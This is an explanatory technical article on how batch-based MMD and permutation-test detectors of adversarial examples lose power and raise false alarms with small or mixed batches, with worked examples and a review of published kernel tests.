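# Batch-based detection of adversarial inputs: why small and mixed batches make it unreliable, and how to detect shifts from fewer samples

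## What a batch-based detector does

A batch-based detector is a statistical monitor that checks the inputs to a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. It collects incoming inputs into a query batch and compares the batch with a reference set of stored clean inputs. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, it flags the whole batch. Below, m is the number of inputs in the query batch, n is the number in the reference set, and η, the adversarial share, is the fraction of the query batch that is adversarial.

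### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An attacker starts from an ordinary input x that the classifier gets right and looks for a nearby input x′ that it gets wrong. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines "nearby" as a distance between x and x′ below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range, which a person will hardly notice.

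*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that an attack with practically the same budget, ε = 0.031, reduced an unprotected face classifier's accuracy on test images from 95.8 per cent to zero.

That experiment used AutoAttack, one of two attacks that researchers use as standard tests. The other is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small steps that raise the classifier's error, pulling the input back whenever a step exceeds the budget. AutoAttack runs four attacks, two of them based on PGD, and counts an input as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a widely accepted test of robustness. In their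 standard form, both attacks target only the classifier. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the detector, which makes it a much harder test.

### Detection as a two-sample test

Clean inputs follow a distribution P, and the inputs in the query batch follow a distribution Q. The detector has n draws from P and m draws from Q, and it uses a two-sample test to test the null hypothesis P = Q against the alternative P ≠ Q. The test computes one number from both sets of draws, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number exceeds a threshold.

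The alternative hypothesis, P ≠ Q, can be true without an attack. For example, it is true of a batch of night-time photographs when the reference photographs were taken by day. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), who present a detector for small and mixed batches in *USAD*, state that harmless shifts can also trigger an alarm.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A scale parameter controls how fast it falls. Practitioners often set this parameter to the median distance between the inputs, which *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) calls the median heuristic.

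Behind every such kernel stands a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and k(a, b) is the inner product of the two inputs' lists. Averaging the lists over a whole distribution gives its mean embedding, a single point that represents the distribution. The MMD is the distance between the points for P and Q. Nobody has to write the features out, because, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the squared distance needs only kernel values:

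MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here E is the average over random draws, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity among clean inputs to the average similarity among queries, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are identical. Some kernels don't guarantee this. Gretton and colleagues cite the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails.

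A detector never has P and Q themselves, so it works with an estimate from the two samples:

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n−1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m−1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j. Leaving out each input's similarity to itself makes the estimate unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages out to the true squared MMD. A single estimate can therefore be negative, even though the true value is never below zero.

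A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the reference set be the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and the batch 4 and 5, and let similarity halve with every unit of distance, so that k(a, b) = 2^(−|a−b|). (This is a Laplace kernel.)

- The three reference pairs score 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, an average of 0.417.
- The one pair inside the batch scores 1/2.
- The six cross pairs score 1/16, 1/32, 1/8, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/8, an average of 0.109.

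The estimate is therefore 0.417 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.109, or about 0.70.

For images, a and b are usually semantic features, the numbers a trained classifier computes for an input just before its final layer, rather than raw pixels. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied the kernel to these features, and most later detectors have done the same. The formulas are the same for features as for pixels.

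### The permutation test

Whether 0.70 is large depends on what the same calculation gives when there is no difference to find. The permutation test answers that from the data in hand:

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference set and the real batch.
2. Pool all n + m inputs and discard the record of which came from where.
3. Pick n of them at random as a pretend reference set, treat the other m as a pretend batch, and compute the statistic again.
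4. Repeat step 3 R times, typically some hundreds of times.
5. Count the shuffles, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). Flag the batch if this is no greater than a level α fixed beforehand, commonly 5 per cent.

In the toy case, five numbers can be split into three and two in only ten ways, so we can list every statistic. They are 0.70, 0.45, 0.26, −0.01, −0.07, −0.18, −0.18, −0.26, −0.34 and −0.36, which average zero, as expected. The real split has the highest value of the ten, so its p-value is 1/10. That is the smallest p-value this division of five inputs can give, so with α at 5 per cent the batch passes, even though 4 and 5 clearly differ from 0, 1 and 2. A larger reference set quickly removes this obstacle, since 100 reference inputs and 10 queries can be split in about 47 trillion ways, but it doesn't make the ten queries more informative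 about Q.

If P = Q, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, so the real split is like any random split and is as likely to rank first as last. It therefore ranks in the top 5 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that this holds for any number of random shuffles, provided the original ordering counts as one of them. The proof uses no large-sample approximation, so the guarantee holds equally for batches of ten and a thousand.

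The "+ 1" in step 5 counts the original ordering. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that dropping it and using b/R produces too many false positives. With α at 5 per cent, the true false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, with 20 shuffles, and still 5.9 per cent with 100. Under the correct formula, the p-value can never fall below 1/(R + 1), so an operator who wants α at one in a thousand needs at least 999 shuffles per batch.

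### False-alarm rate and power

Two numbers describe how well such a test works. The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is how often the detector flags a batch that is entirely clean. Power is how often it flags a batch that contains adversarial examples.

The permutation test controls only the false-alarm rate. Even so, a service that tests 1,000 clean batches a day at α = 5 per cent should expect up to 50 false alarms a day. No test can offer a comparable guarantee for power without assumptions about how P and Q differ. In a construction by Gretton and colleagues, Q picks at random, with replacement, from a fixed list of 2,500 clean inputs drawn from P. Q differs from P, but more than 60 per cent of the time a batch of 50 from Q contains no repeats, and no statistic can distinguish such a batch from 50 fresh draws from P. Power therefore depends on using a statistic that matches the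 traces attacks leave and on having enough adversarial inputs in the batch.

### Why anyone judges batches

Judging each input separately would be more useful, and many detectors try to do so. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight of these per-input detectors experimentally. Some of the methods they review learn from adversarial examples made with known attacks, which makes them weaker against new attacks. In principle, a batch test needs clean inputs and a kernel but no adversarial examples, though tuning the kernel on known attacks brings back the dependence on them. The batch test also has the false-alarm guarantee described above, which per-input detectors generally lack.

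Testing a batch also combines weak evidence from many inputs. Suppose a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among clean inputs, and adversarial inputs score 0.3 higher on average. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a test on a single adversarial input catches it about 9 per cent of the time. The average over 100 clean inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same shift of 0.3 is three standard deviations, and the test catches a fully adversarial batch of 100 about 91 per cent of the time.

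Theory also gives a reason to doubt per-input detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for budget ε can be used to build a robust classifier for budget ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either labels that input correctly or refuses.

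The construction first runs the detector on an input perturbed by at most ε/2 from x. If the detector classifies the input, the construction uses that label. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches within ε/2 of the perturbed input for any point the detector does classify, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is in range. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label there must be correct. The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so the construction does not produce usable classifiers, which is the main limit of the result. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing time, seems to limit robust classification.

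The theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors that look too good. One detector reported 75 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, against perturbations of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. The theorem implies that a classifier could then reach 75 per cent at 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time reached 30 per cent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Most of them had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

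The proof requires an answer for each input, so the theorem does not cover detectors that answer only for a whole batch. This is not evidence that batch detectors are strong. A batch detector tested only against fixed attacks deserves the same suspicion as the twelve.

A batch-based detector gives no verdict on individual inputs. If 5 queries out of 50 are adversarial and the alarm goes off, the operator can't tell which 5, and blocking the batch rejects 45 legitimate requests. If the alarm doesn't go off, all 50 go through. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the test as a first layer, in which a flagged batch is a reason to slow down the source, switch on more resource-intensive defences or send the traffic to a person. The operator also has to wait for a batch to fill or test a sliding window over recent queries.

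### Two meanings of "unstable"

People who call batch detectors unstable may have either of two faults in mind, and the remedies differ.

The false-alarm rate can vary with the batch. A permutation test guarantees its false-alarm rate only if the inputs are independent and the reference set represents normal traffic. Successive video frames break the first assumption, and a change of season can break the second. Gao and colleagues produced dependent data by attacking the classifier's own training images and by attacking each test image four times. In both cases, an ordinary MMD test exceeded its nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Operators who rely on the nominal rate will then trust alarms too much, and a bigger batch does not fix this.

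The other fault is that the detector can lose power while its false-alarm rate stays at the intended level. The loss depends on m and η and can be drastic. Zhou and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' detector on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It flagged 83 per cent of fully adversarial batches, but only 5.2 per cent of batches in which a fifth of the images were adversarial. It flagged 4.0 per cent of batches with no adversarial images.

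## How batch size and the share of adversarial inputs set the error rates

The power of an MMD test has no short formula, but the power of a simpler test does. The simpler test gives each input a single score and raises an alarm when the batch's average score exceeds a threshold. It has most of the same problems with small and mixed batches. Suppose that clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that adversarial scores have the same distribution but with mean 1.

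### Power of a test on the average score

The average of m clean scores has a standard deviation of 1/√m. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5 per cent of the time, so a threshold of 1.645/√m gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When a share η of the batch is adversarial, the expected average rises from 0 to η, and the alarm goes off with probability

power ≈ Φ(η√m − 1.645)

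Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Some values:

| Adversarial share η | m = 10 | m = 50 | m = 200 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 20% | 16% | 41% | 88% | >99% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 41% | 94% |
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |

The batch size m and the adversarial share η affect the test's power only through the product η√m. Halving the share therefore requires four times as many inputs for the same power, so 50 inputs at a 20 per cent share and 200 inputs at 10 per cent both give 41 per cent power. Reaching 90 per cent power takes about 8.6/η² inputs, which is 9 if all are adversarial, about 860 at a 10 per cent share and about 86,000 at 1 per cent.

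Other improvements take relatively few extra inputs. Cutting the share of attacks missed from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes 1.8 times as many inputs. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while still catching 90 per cent of attacks, takes 2.2 times as many.

Larger batches make a steady attack easier to detect, but they make a short burst harder to detect because clean inputs fill the rest of the batch. A batch of ten adversarial inputs triggers the alarm 94 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 41 per cent when the batch also contains 40 clean inputs, and to 9 per cent when it contains 990.

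The formula assumes that exactly ηm inputs are adversarial. If each input is adversarial with probability η, independently of the others, the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1 + η(1 − η). At m = 50 and η = 20 per cent, this changes the power by less than one percentage point. The formula also assumes that the detector uses the exact clean mean and standard deviation, as if the reference set were infinite. Finally, it assumes a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of d standard deviations, η√m becomes ηd√m, so halving the shift reduces the power as much as halving η. Averaging works well when many inputs shift slightly, but a test on the highest scores is better at finding a few inputs with extreme scores.

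### Fixed and recalibrated thresholds

The threshold 1.645/√m depends on the batch size m. For batches of 100, it is 0.1645. If traffic slows and the operator tests batches of 25 against that same threshold, clean batches exceed it about 21 per cent of the time, because the average of 25 clean scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. With batches of 10, the false-alarm rate is 30 per cent. The next table compares this fixed threshold with one that the operator recalculates for every batch size. The power figures are for a 20 per cent adversarial share.

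| Batch size | False alarms, fixed threshold | Power, fixed threshold | False alarms, recalibrated | Power, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 54% | 5% | 16% |
| 25 | 21% | 57% | 5% | 26% |
| 100 | 5% | 64% | 5% | 64% |
| 400 | 0.05% | 76% | 5% | 99% |

With the fixed threshold, detection appears to work well in small batches, but only because so many batches of any kind trigger the alarm. Recalibrating the threshold removes the excess alarms and shows that ten inputs provide little evidence of an attack. In large batches, the fixed threshold is too strict and misses attacks that a recalibrated one would catch. Both columns of false alarms come from the same scores and the same attack, so a report that a detector "becomes unstable" in small batches is hard to interpret without knowing how its threshold was set.

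The permutation test recalibrates automatically when the batch size changes, because every shuffle uses the actual n and m, but a threshold stored to save computing time stays fixed. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which presents a batch-based defence called DDAD, warns that very small batches affect DDAD's stability. It also suggests processing smaller batches when data arrive slowly. This is reasonable for a service that cannot wait, but each smaller size needs its own threshold.

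Some field evidence on thresholds comes from tests with artificial drift, not adversarial inputs. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected drift into a 137.5-million-row table that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. A test with a fixed distance threshold had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent. An MMD test with a threshold calibrated for the no-drift case had a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent and detected 80.4 per cent of the stronger drifts. The two tests also used different statistics, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap in false-positive rates.

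### How mixing dilutes the MMD

The same scaling holds for the MMD. Let A be the distribution of adversarial inputs. If the clean part of the batch still follows P, the batch as a whole follows the mixture

Q = (1 − η)P + ηA

A mean embedding is an average, so the embedding of the mixture is the same mixture of the two embeddings. Write μ for an embedding. Then

μ(Q) − μ(P) = (1 − η)μ(P) + ημ(A) − μ(P) = η[μ(A) − μ(P)]

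The batch has moved a fraction η of the way from the clean point to the adversarial one. The test statistic is a squared distance, so

MMD²(P, Q) = η² MMD²(P, A)

A batch that is one-fifth adversarial has 4 per cent of the squared MMD of a fully adversarial batch, and one that is one-tenth adversarial has 1 per cent.

With m inputs on each side, each estimated embedding has an error of order 1/√m, so the squared distance between two such estimates fluctuates by order 1/m, even when P = Q. *Compress Then Test* (2023) derives this for the unbiased estimate and finds that the 5 per cent threshold is of the same order. The signal is proportional to η² and the noise to 1/m, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to η²m. If η is halved, keeping the same ratio takes about four times as much data.

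That comparison leaves out the extra noise that appears once P and Q differ. *Compress Then Test* includes it. Writing D for MMD(P, Q), it gives a large-sample condition for reaching a chosen power:

D² − aD/√m − K/m ≥ 0

The number a grows with the desired power, and K grows as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. Substituting D = ηD₁, where D₁ is the MMD between clean and purely adversarial inputs, and multiplying by m gives the condition u² − au − K ≥ 0, where u = η√m D₁. The share η and batch size m appear only in the product η√m, as in the one-score test.

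It is easy to get this wrong. The large-sample power formula of Gao and colleagues is, up to a constant,

power → Φ(√n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ))

for n inputs on each side, where r comes from the threshold and σ measures the noise of the estimate when P and Q differ. Someone who replaces MMD² by η²MMD² in the first term and leaves σ alone will conclude that halving the share takes sixteen times the data. But σ shrinks too. It is the variation of a quantity that is itself proportional to μ(P) − μ(Q), so it falls roughly in step with η. One factor of η cancels, and the answer is four again.

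The test on the average score uses the fact that adversarial scores are higher, whereas the MMD adds up differences in every direction, most of which contain only noise. For small shares, the MMD's power therefore rises with η² instead of η, and it stays near the false-alarm rate up to a larger share. The figures already quoted for Gao and colleagues' detector on batches of 50 allow a rough check. The detector flagged 83 per cent of fully adversarial batches. If one chooses d so that the one-score formula matches that rate, the formula predicts 13 per cent at a one-fifth share, or 6 per cent with η² in place of η. Zhou and colleagues measured 5.2 per cent. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation treats the noise as normal and constant, which it is not. It does suggest that detection collapses in mixed batches simply because the clean inputs dilute the adversarial ones.

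### Effective sample size and the limit set by the reference set

So far the clean distribution has been either known exactly or sampled as often as the queries. With n reference inputs and m queries, the difference between the two average scores has variance 1/n + 1/m. This equals 1/N, where

N = nm/(n + m)

is the effective sample size. The power formula becomes Φ(η√N − 1.645).

Zhou and colleagues give a general version for the two statistics in their detector. One compares the spread of semantic features in the two sets, and the other compares how those features respond to added noise. Let Δ be the difference in such a statistic between clean and purely adversarial inputs. Provided that ηΔ is clearly larger than √(log(1/α)/N), the probability of missing the attack is at most of the order of

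exp(−C·N·η²·Δ²)

for some constant C. The proof sketch has three steps:

1. Mixing reduces the true difference between the batch and the clean distribution from Δ to ηΔ.
2. Sampling error in the measured difference is of order 1/√N, and errors much larger than that are exponentially rare. The permutation threshold is of order √(log(1/α)/N).
3. If ηΔ is well above that threshold, a miss requires a sampling error comparable to ηΔ itself, and the probability of such an error is the bound above.

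Their second statistic is an MMD computed on different features, so the argument carries over to an ordinary MMD test, with MMD(P, A) as Δ. Because the bound leaves C unspecified, an operator cannot use it to calculate how many inputs to collect. It does show that, with Δ held constant, halving the share of adversarial inputs quadruples the effective sample size required. It also implies that no batch is large enough to detect an attack that leaves the chosen statistic unchanged, because Δ is then zero.

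Effective sample size matters most when the reference set is small. With n = 100, a batch of 50 gives N = 33. A batch of 1,000, twenty times as many queries, gives only N = 91, and N cannot exceed 100 however large the batch. In the one-score model with a 10 per cent share, the larger batch raises power from 14 per cent to 24 per cent, and no batch can raise it above 26 per cent. With an infinite reference set, the same 1,000 queries would give 94 per cent. Zhou and colleagues therefore require n and m to grow together in their theorems showing that power approaches 1 in large samples.

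Enlarging the reference set is usually easy, because reference inputs are clean data already in storage. A reference set ten times the size of the batch gives N = 0.91m, and there is little to gain beyond that. The main obstacle is computing time, which for an exact kernel test grows with the square of the number of inputs. Pullu and colleagues put the test's practical limit at a few thousand rows.

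A small reference set can also push a detector's false-alarm rate far from the intended 5 per cent. The 5 per cent guarantee is an average over all the reference sets an operator might have drawn, but a deployed detector usually compares every batch with the same set, so its own rate can stay too high or too low. In the one-score model with 100 reference inputs and batches of 1,000, clean batches practically never trigger the alarm if the reference set's average is exactly right, but 81 per cent do if it is two standard errors too low. With the same number of reference inputs and batches of 50, the rates are 2 and 27 per cent. With 10,000 reference inputs and batches of 1,000, they are 4 and 14 per cent. Running the detector on fresh clean traffic before deployment would show whether the reference set causes too many false alarms.

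### What changes in very small batches

The share of adversarial inputs in a small batch varies by chance. If 10 per cent of the traffic is adversarial, a batch of ten contains one adversarial input on average, but 35 per cent of such batches contain none (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). These are indistinguishable from batches of clean traffic, so a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags only 5 per cent of them. Even if it caught every batch with at least one adversarial input, its power would be only 67 per cent.

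At this rate, few batches of 50 contain no adversarial inputs, but the number still varies, usually between one and nine. In the one-score model, the chance of an alarm is 7 per cent with one adversarial input and 35 per cent with nine, though the underlying attack is the same. The number is likely to vary more in real attacks, because adversarial inputs often depend on one another, for instance when several come from the same photograph.

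Experiments commonly remove this variation by fixing the number of adversarial inputs in each batch. Zhou and colleagues multiply the share by the batch size and round down, so a batch of 50 at a nominal 1 per cent contains no adversarial inputs. They point out that their result for this case measures the false-alarm rate instead of power. A detection rate published for "10 per cent" applies to batches with exactly that share, and an operator should expect more variation between batches.

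When both sets are tiny, the permutation test has too few possible splits to produce a small p-value, as in the toy case of five numbers. If the sets are the same size, the smallest possible p-value doubles, because swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged and every split therefore ties with its mirror image. With three inputs in each set, there are 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10 per cent. With four in each set, there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9 per cent.

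### Clean batches with an unusual class mix

Chance also affects which classes appear in a batch. A batch of ten images from ten equally common classes lacks three or four of the classes on average. This variation does not break the false-alarm guarantee, because the shuffled batches used to set the threshold vary in the same way. The guarantee can fail when the mix of classes changes for a reason other than chance.

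Suppose that cats make up 10 per cent of the reference photographs but, after a cat video becomes popular, 20 per cent of the queries, while the other classes keep their proportions to one another. The new traffic is equivalent to a mixture of 89 per cent ordinary traffic and 11 per cent additional cat photographs. The dilution formula therefore applies with η = 0.11 and the distribution of cat photographs in place of the adversarial distribution A. The MMD alone cannot distinguish this shift from the presence of adversarial inputs. Semantic features may make the problem worse, because training a classifier separates the classes in these features and so places cats far from the average photograph.

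If the new class mix raises the average clean score by 0.1 in the one-score model, the change is as large as a 10 per cent adversarial share would cause, so the false-alarm rate follows the same formula as the power. It is 9 per cent for batches of 10, 26 per cent for batches of 100 and 94 per cent for batches of 1,000. Larger batches increase power, but they also make these false alarms more likely.

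In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) argue that such changes are normal in practice. Different age groups use an application at different times of the week, news stories cause surges of similar searches, and food orders depend on the weather. Their simplest experiment shows how strongly a standard test can react to such changes. Each data point has a context, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a feature equal to the context plus noise. The queries keep the same relation between context and feature, but their contexts come from a narrower range. They ran an ordinary MMD test 100 times, with 1,000 points on each side, and compared its p-values with the even spread between 0 and 1 that a well-calibrated test should produce.

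The largest gap between the two distributions was 0.10 when the contexts did not change, which is within the range expected by chance. When the standard deviation of the contexts fell by half, the gap was 0.96. Because the p-values were crowded near zero, a gap that large means at least 96 per cent of them were 0.04 or lower, so a test at the 5 per cent level would have raised an alarm almost every time.

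A change in class mix alone can set off a shift detector. This is easy to produce in artificial data with a single feature, and it also happens with real images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and changed only how common each diagnosis was in the test set. Tests on the classifier's outputs detected this change best, while MMD tests on image features detected it in fewer than half the cases on average. These detections are useful for monitoring disease rates, but they are false alarms when the goal is to find adversarial examples. The result suggests that changes in class mix cause more false alarms in a detector built on the classifier's outputs than in one built on features. However, most of these tasks had only two classes, and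 features that separate ten or a thousand classes might react more strongly.

When Roschewitz and colleagues resampled test sets without any shift, false-alarm rates stayed near 5 per cent for most datasets and methods. The exception was the output-based test on mammograms, which had a somewhat higher rate. They attribute this to drawing small random test sets from data with very unequal classes. Another possible cause is that each examination contributed four related images, which a standard test on outputs treats as independent. Their MMD test kept the four images together when it shuffled the data.

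A change in the class mix can also shift the false-alarm rate of detectors that score inputs individually, even if every input is clean. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that this happens because a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes. In its example with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the deviation was only about 1 per cent. A batch test that pools such scores can turn a small deviation into a large one, because averaging removes the random noise and leaves the shift.

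Both groups that studied batches also propose a correction. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the batch's class mix from the classifier's outputs, resample the reference set to match it, and rerun the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to the class mix. The method correctly identified changes in class mix in 85 per cent of cases with 500 test images and 95 per cent with 1,000.

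Cobb and Van Looveren keep the whole reference set but give weight mainly to comparisons between inputs with similar contexts, such as the time of day, the weather or the class that the model predicts. Their permutation step assigns the labels "reference" and "query" with probabilities that depend on the context, instead of shuffling them freely, so that a shuffled batch has the same unusual mix of contexts as the real one. In a test with photographs from six broad categories, the method controlled its false alarms when the queries covered only some of the categories. It was also more powerful than the ordinary MMD test when only one or two categories had really changed.

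Neither set of experiments includes adversarial examples, and both corrections may have difficulty with them. An attack changes the class that the model predicts, and both corrections can depend on that prediction. If the classifier labels a batch of attacked cats as dogs, the batch would be compared with real dogs, which might make the attack easier or harder to detect, depending on the features. Using a context that the attack does not change, such as the time of day, avoids this problem. Small batches add to the difficulty because 50 queries spread over ten classes leave only five per class, and Cobb and Van Looveren's method sets aside a quarter of the queries' contexts for a separate step.

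Cobb and Van Looveren observe that the common response is to make the detector less sensitive. The detector then misses weaker attacks, even with large batches. Suppose an operator wants at most 5 per cent false alarms even when the class mix raises the average clean score by 0.1. For batches of 1,000, the threshold has to rise from 0.052 to 0.152. With the usual class mix, a 10 per cent adversarial share then triggers the alarm only 5 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent, while a 20 per cent share still triggers it 94 per cent of the time. As batches grow, the threshold approaches 0.1, and any attack that moves the average by less than that goes undetected.

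## The kernel tests of 2017 and 2021

Attempts to detect adversarial examples with a kernel two-sample test go back at least to Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They reported that 10 to 100 adversarial inputs were usually enough for the test to detect them. That result did not hold for colour photographs, and Gao and colleagues later explained why and redesigned the test.

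### The 2017 test

Grosse and colleagues began by arguing that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data. A classifier labels most of its training data correctly. If adversarial examples followed the same distribution, it would label most of them correctly too, and they would not be adversarial.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in practice. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy misclassifies 1 per cent of clean inputs and 100 per cent of successful attacks. A detector can't use this difference directly because, without the correct labels, it can't tell which inputs are misclassified. It has only a kernel, which may score the two groups almost alike.

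The experiments used three datasets. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. DREBIN records which features are present in each of 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious. Grosse and colleagues kept 955 of those features. MicroRNA has five measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, about a third of them from people with breast cancer.

There were also four attacks:

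- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that changes every feature by up to ε.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes a few features, picking the most effective one each time.
- An attack on support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, pushes the input straight towards that boundary.
- An attack on decision trees looks for the nearest branch that ends in another class and changes only the features that lead there.

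For each test, Grosse and colleagues drew equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs and computed the MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the raw features. They used the biased estimate, which includes each input's similarity to itself and is therefore above zero even when the distributions are identical. This is harmless if the threshold is computed from values with the same bias. They set the threshold with 10,000 bootstrap iterations, which they describe as resampling the available data with replacement, and rejected the null hypothesis when the p-value was below 5 per cent. Resampling with replacement doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate exactly, as a permutation test does, but clean samples passed about 95 per cent of the time at every size, so the rate was close to the intended 5 per cent.

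They called an attack "confidently detected" at a given sample size if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the null hypothesis. That is a strict standard. A test with 99 per cent power would meet it only 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13), and 200 rejections out of 200 imply a power of at least 98.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The smallest sample sizes that met it were:

| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | MicroRNA |
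|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 10 | no result |
| Decision tree | more than 500 | 50 | 50 |

The missing result is for a case where the attack did too little damage or the classifier was too inaccurate to begin with. Every successful entry is 10, 50 or 100, so the tested sample sizes were probably far apart. An entry of 50 probably means that 10 inputs were too few, but 30 might have been enough.

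### What the small sample sizes depended on

Some of these attacks were very easy to detect. On MNIST, FGSM used ε = 0.275 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 70/255, nearly nine times the limit of 8/255 that is common for colour images. On DREBIN, FGSM and the attack on support vector machines produce fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge makes them easy to detect. A data format check would catch a single such input, whereas the kernel test needed 10 or 50.

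The MMD measurements made before the tests compared clean MNIST digits with various altered ones, in sets of 1,000. Two clean sets were 0.105 apart. FGSM raised the distance to 0.281 with ε = 0.07 and to 0.603 with ε = 0.275, and the attack on support vector machines raised it to 0.524. JSMA, which altered about 20 pixels, raised it only to 0.14. The attack on decision trees altered one pixel on average and left the distance at 0.10, no higher than for clean data. These last two attacks were also the ones that took 100 inputs to detect or went undetected at 500.

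Simple image processing had larger effects than many of the attacks. Mirroring the digits gave a distance of 0.306, blurring them 1.021, and subsampling them 2.159. A scanner that went slightly out of focus would therefore cause a larger shift than any of the attacks did.

A rough calculation shows why the kernel barely responds to one altered pixel. The squared distance between two MNIST digits is typically about 100, and changing one pixel from black to white alters it by at most 1. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between two images and s, set by the median heuristic, is about 10. Changing the pixel therefore changes the similarity score by at most about half a per cent. The score goes up for some pairs of images and down for others, so much of the change cancels in the average.

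The test was also run on favourable batches, in which every input on one side was adversarial (η = 1). Under the scaling rule derived earlier, an attack that takes 50 inputs on each side to detect in a fully adversarial batch would take about 1,250 if only a fifth of the batch were adversarial. However, the equal sample sizes made the test look worse than necessary. With 50 inputs on each side the effective sample size is 25, and an operator with 1,000 stored reference inputs would reach that with 26 queries.

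### Testing one class at a time

Grosse and colleagues also tried to reduce the sample size by running a separate test for each class. This removes the variation between classes, such as the difference between a handwritten 3 and an 8, which can make small adversarial changes harder to detect. They grouped the adversarial inputs either by the class of the original image or by the class the classifier wrongly predicted.

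The number of inputs needed for detection often fell. For FGSM on DREBIN, for example, it fell from 50 to 10. For JSMA on MNIST, it fell from 100 to 50, but only when the inputs were grouped by original class.

These numbers count inputs in a single class. If traffic spreads evenly over ten classes, an operator needs about 500 queries to get 50 in a particular class. For JSMA on MNIST, the ordinary test with 100 inputs would have finished long before that. Testing by class saves time mainly when an attack pushes its inputs into one class, or when there are only two classes, as in the other two datasets.

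It is also unclear which grouping works better. Grosse and colleagues write that comparing inputs with the predicted class was more effective, and that using the original class failed completely for decision trees on MNIST. But in their table, the original class needed fewer inputs in 5 of the 18 comparisons and the same number in the other 13, and the complete failure on MNIST appears under the predicted class. Either the sentence or the column headings must have the two classes swapped. A deployed detector knows only the predicted class, so if the table is right, operators can use only the weaker grouping.

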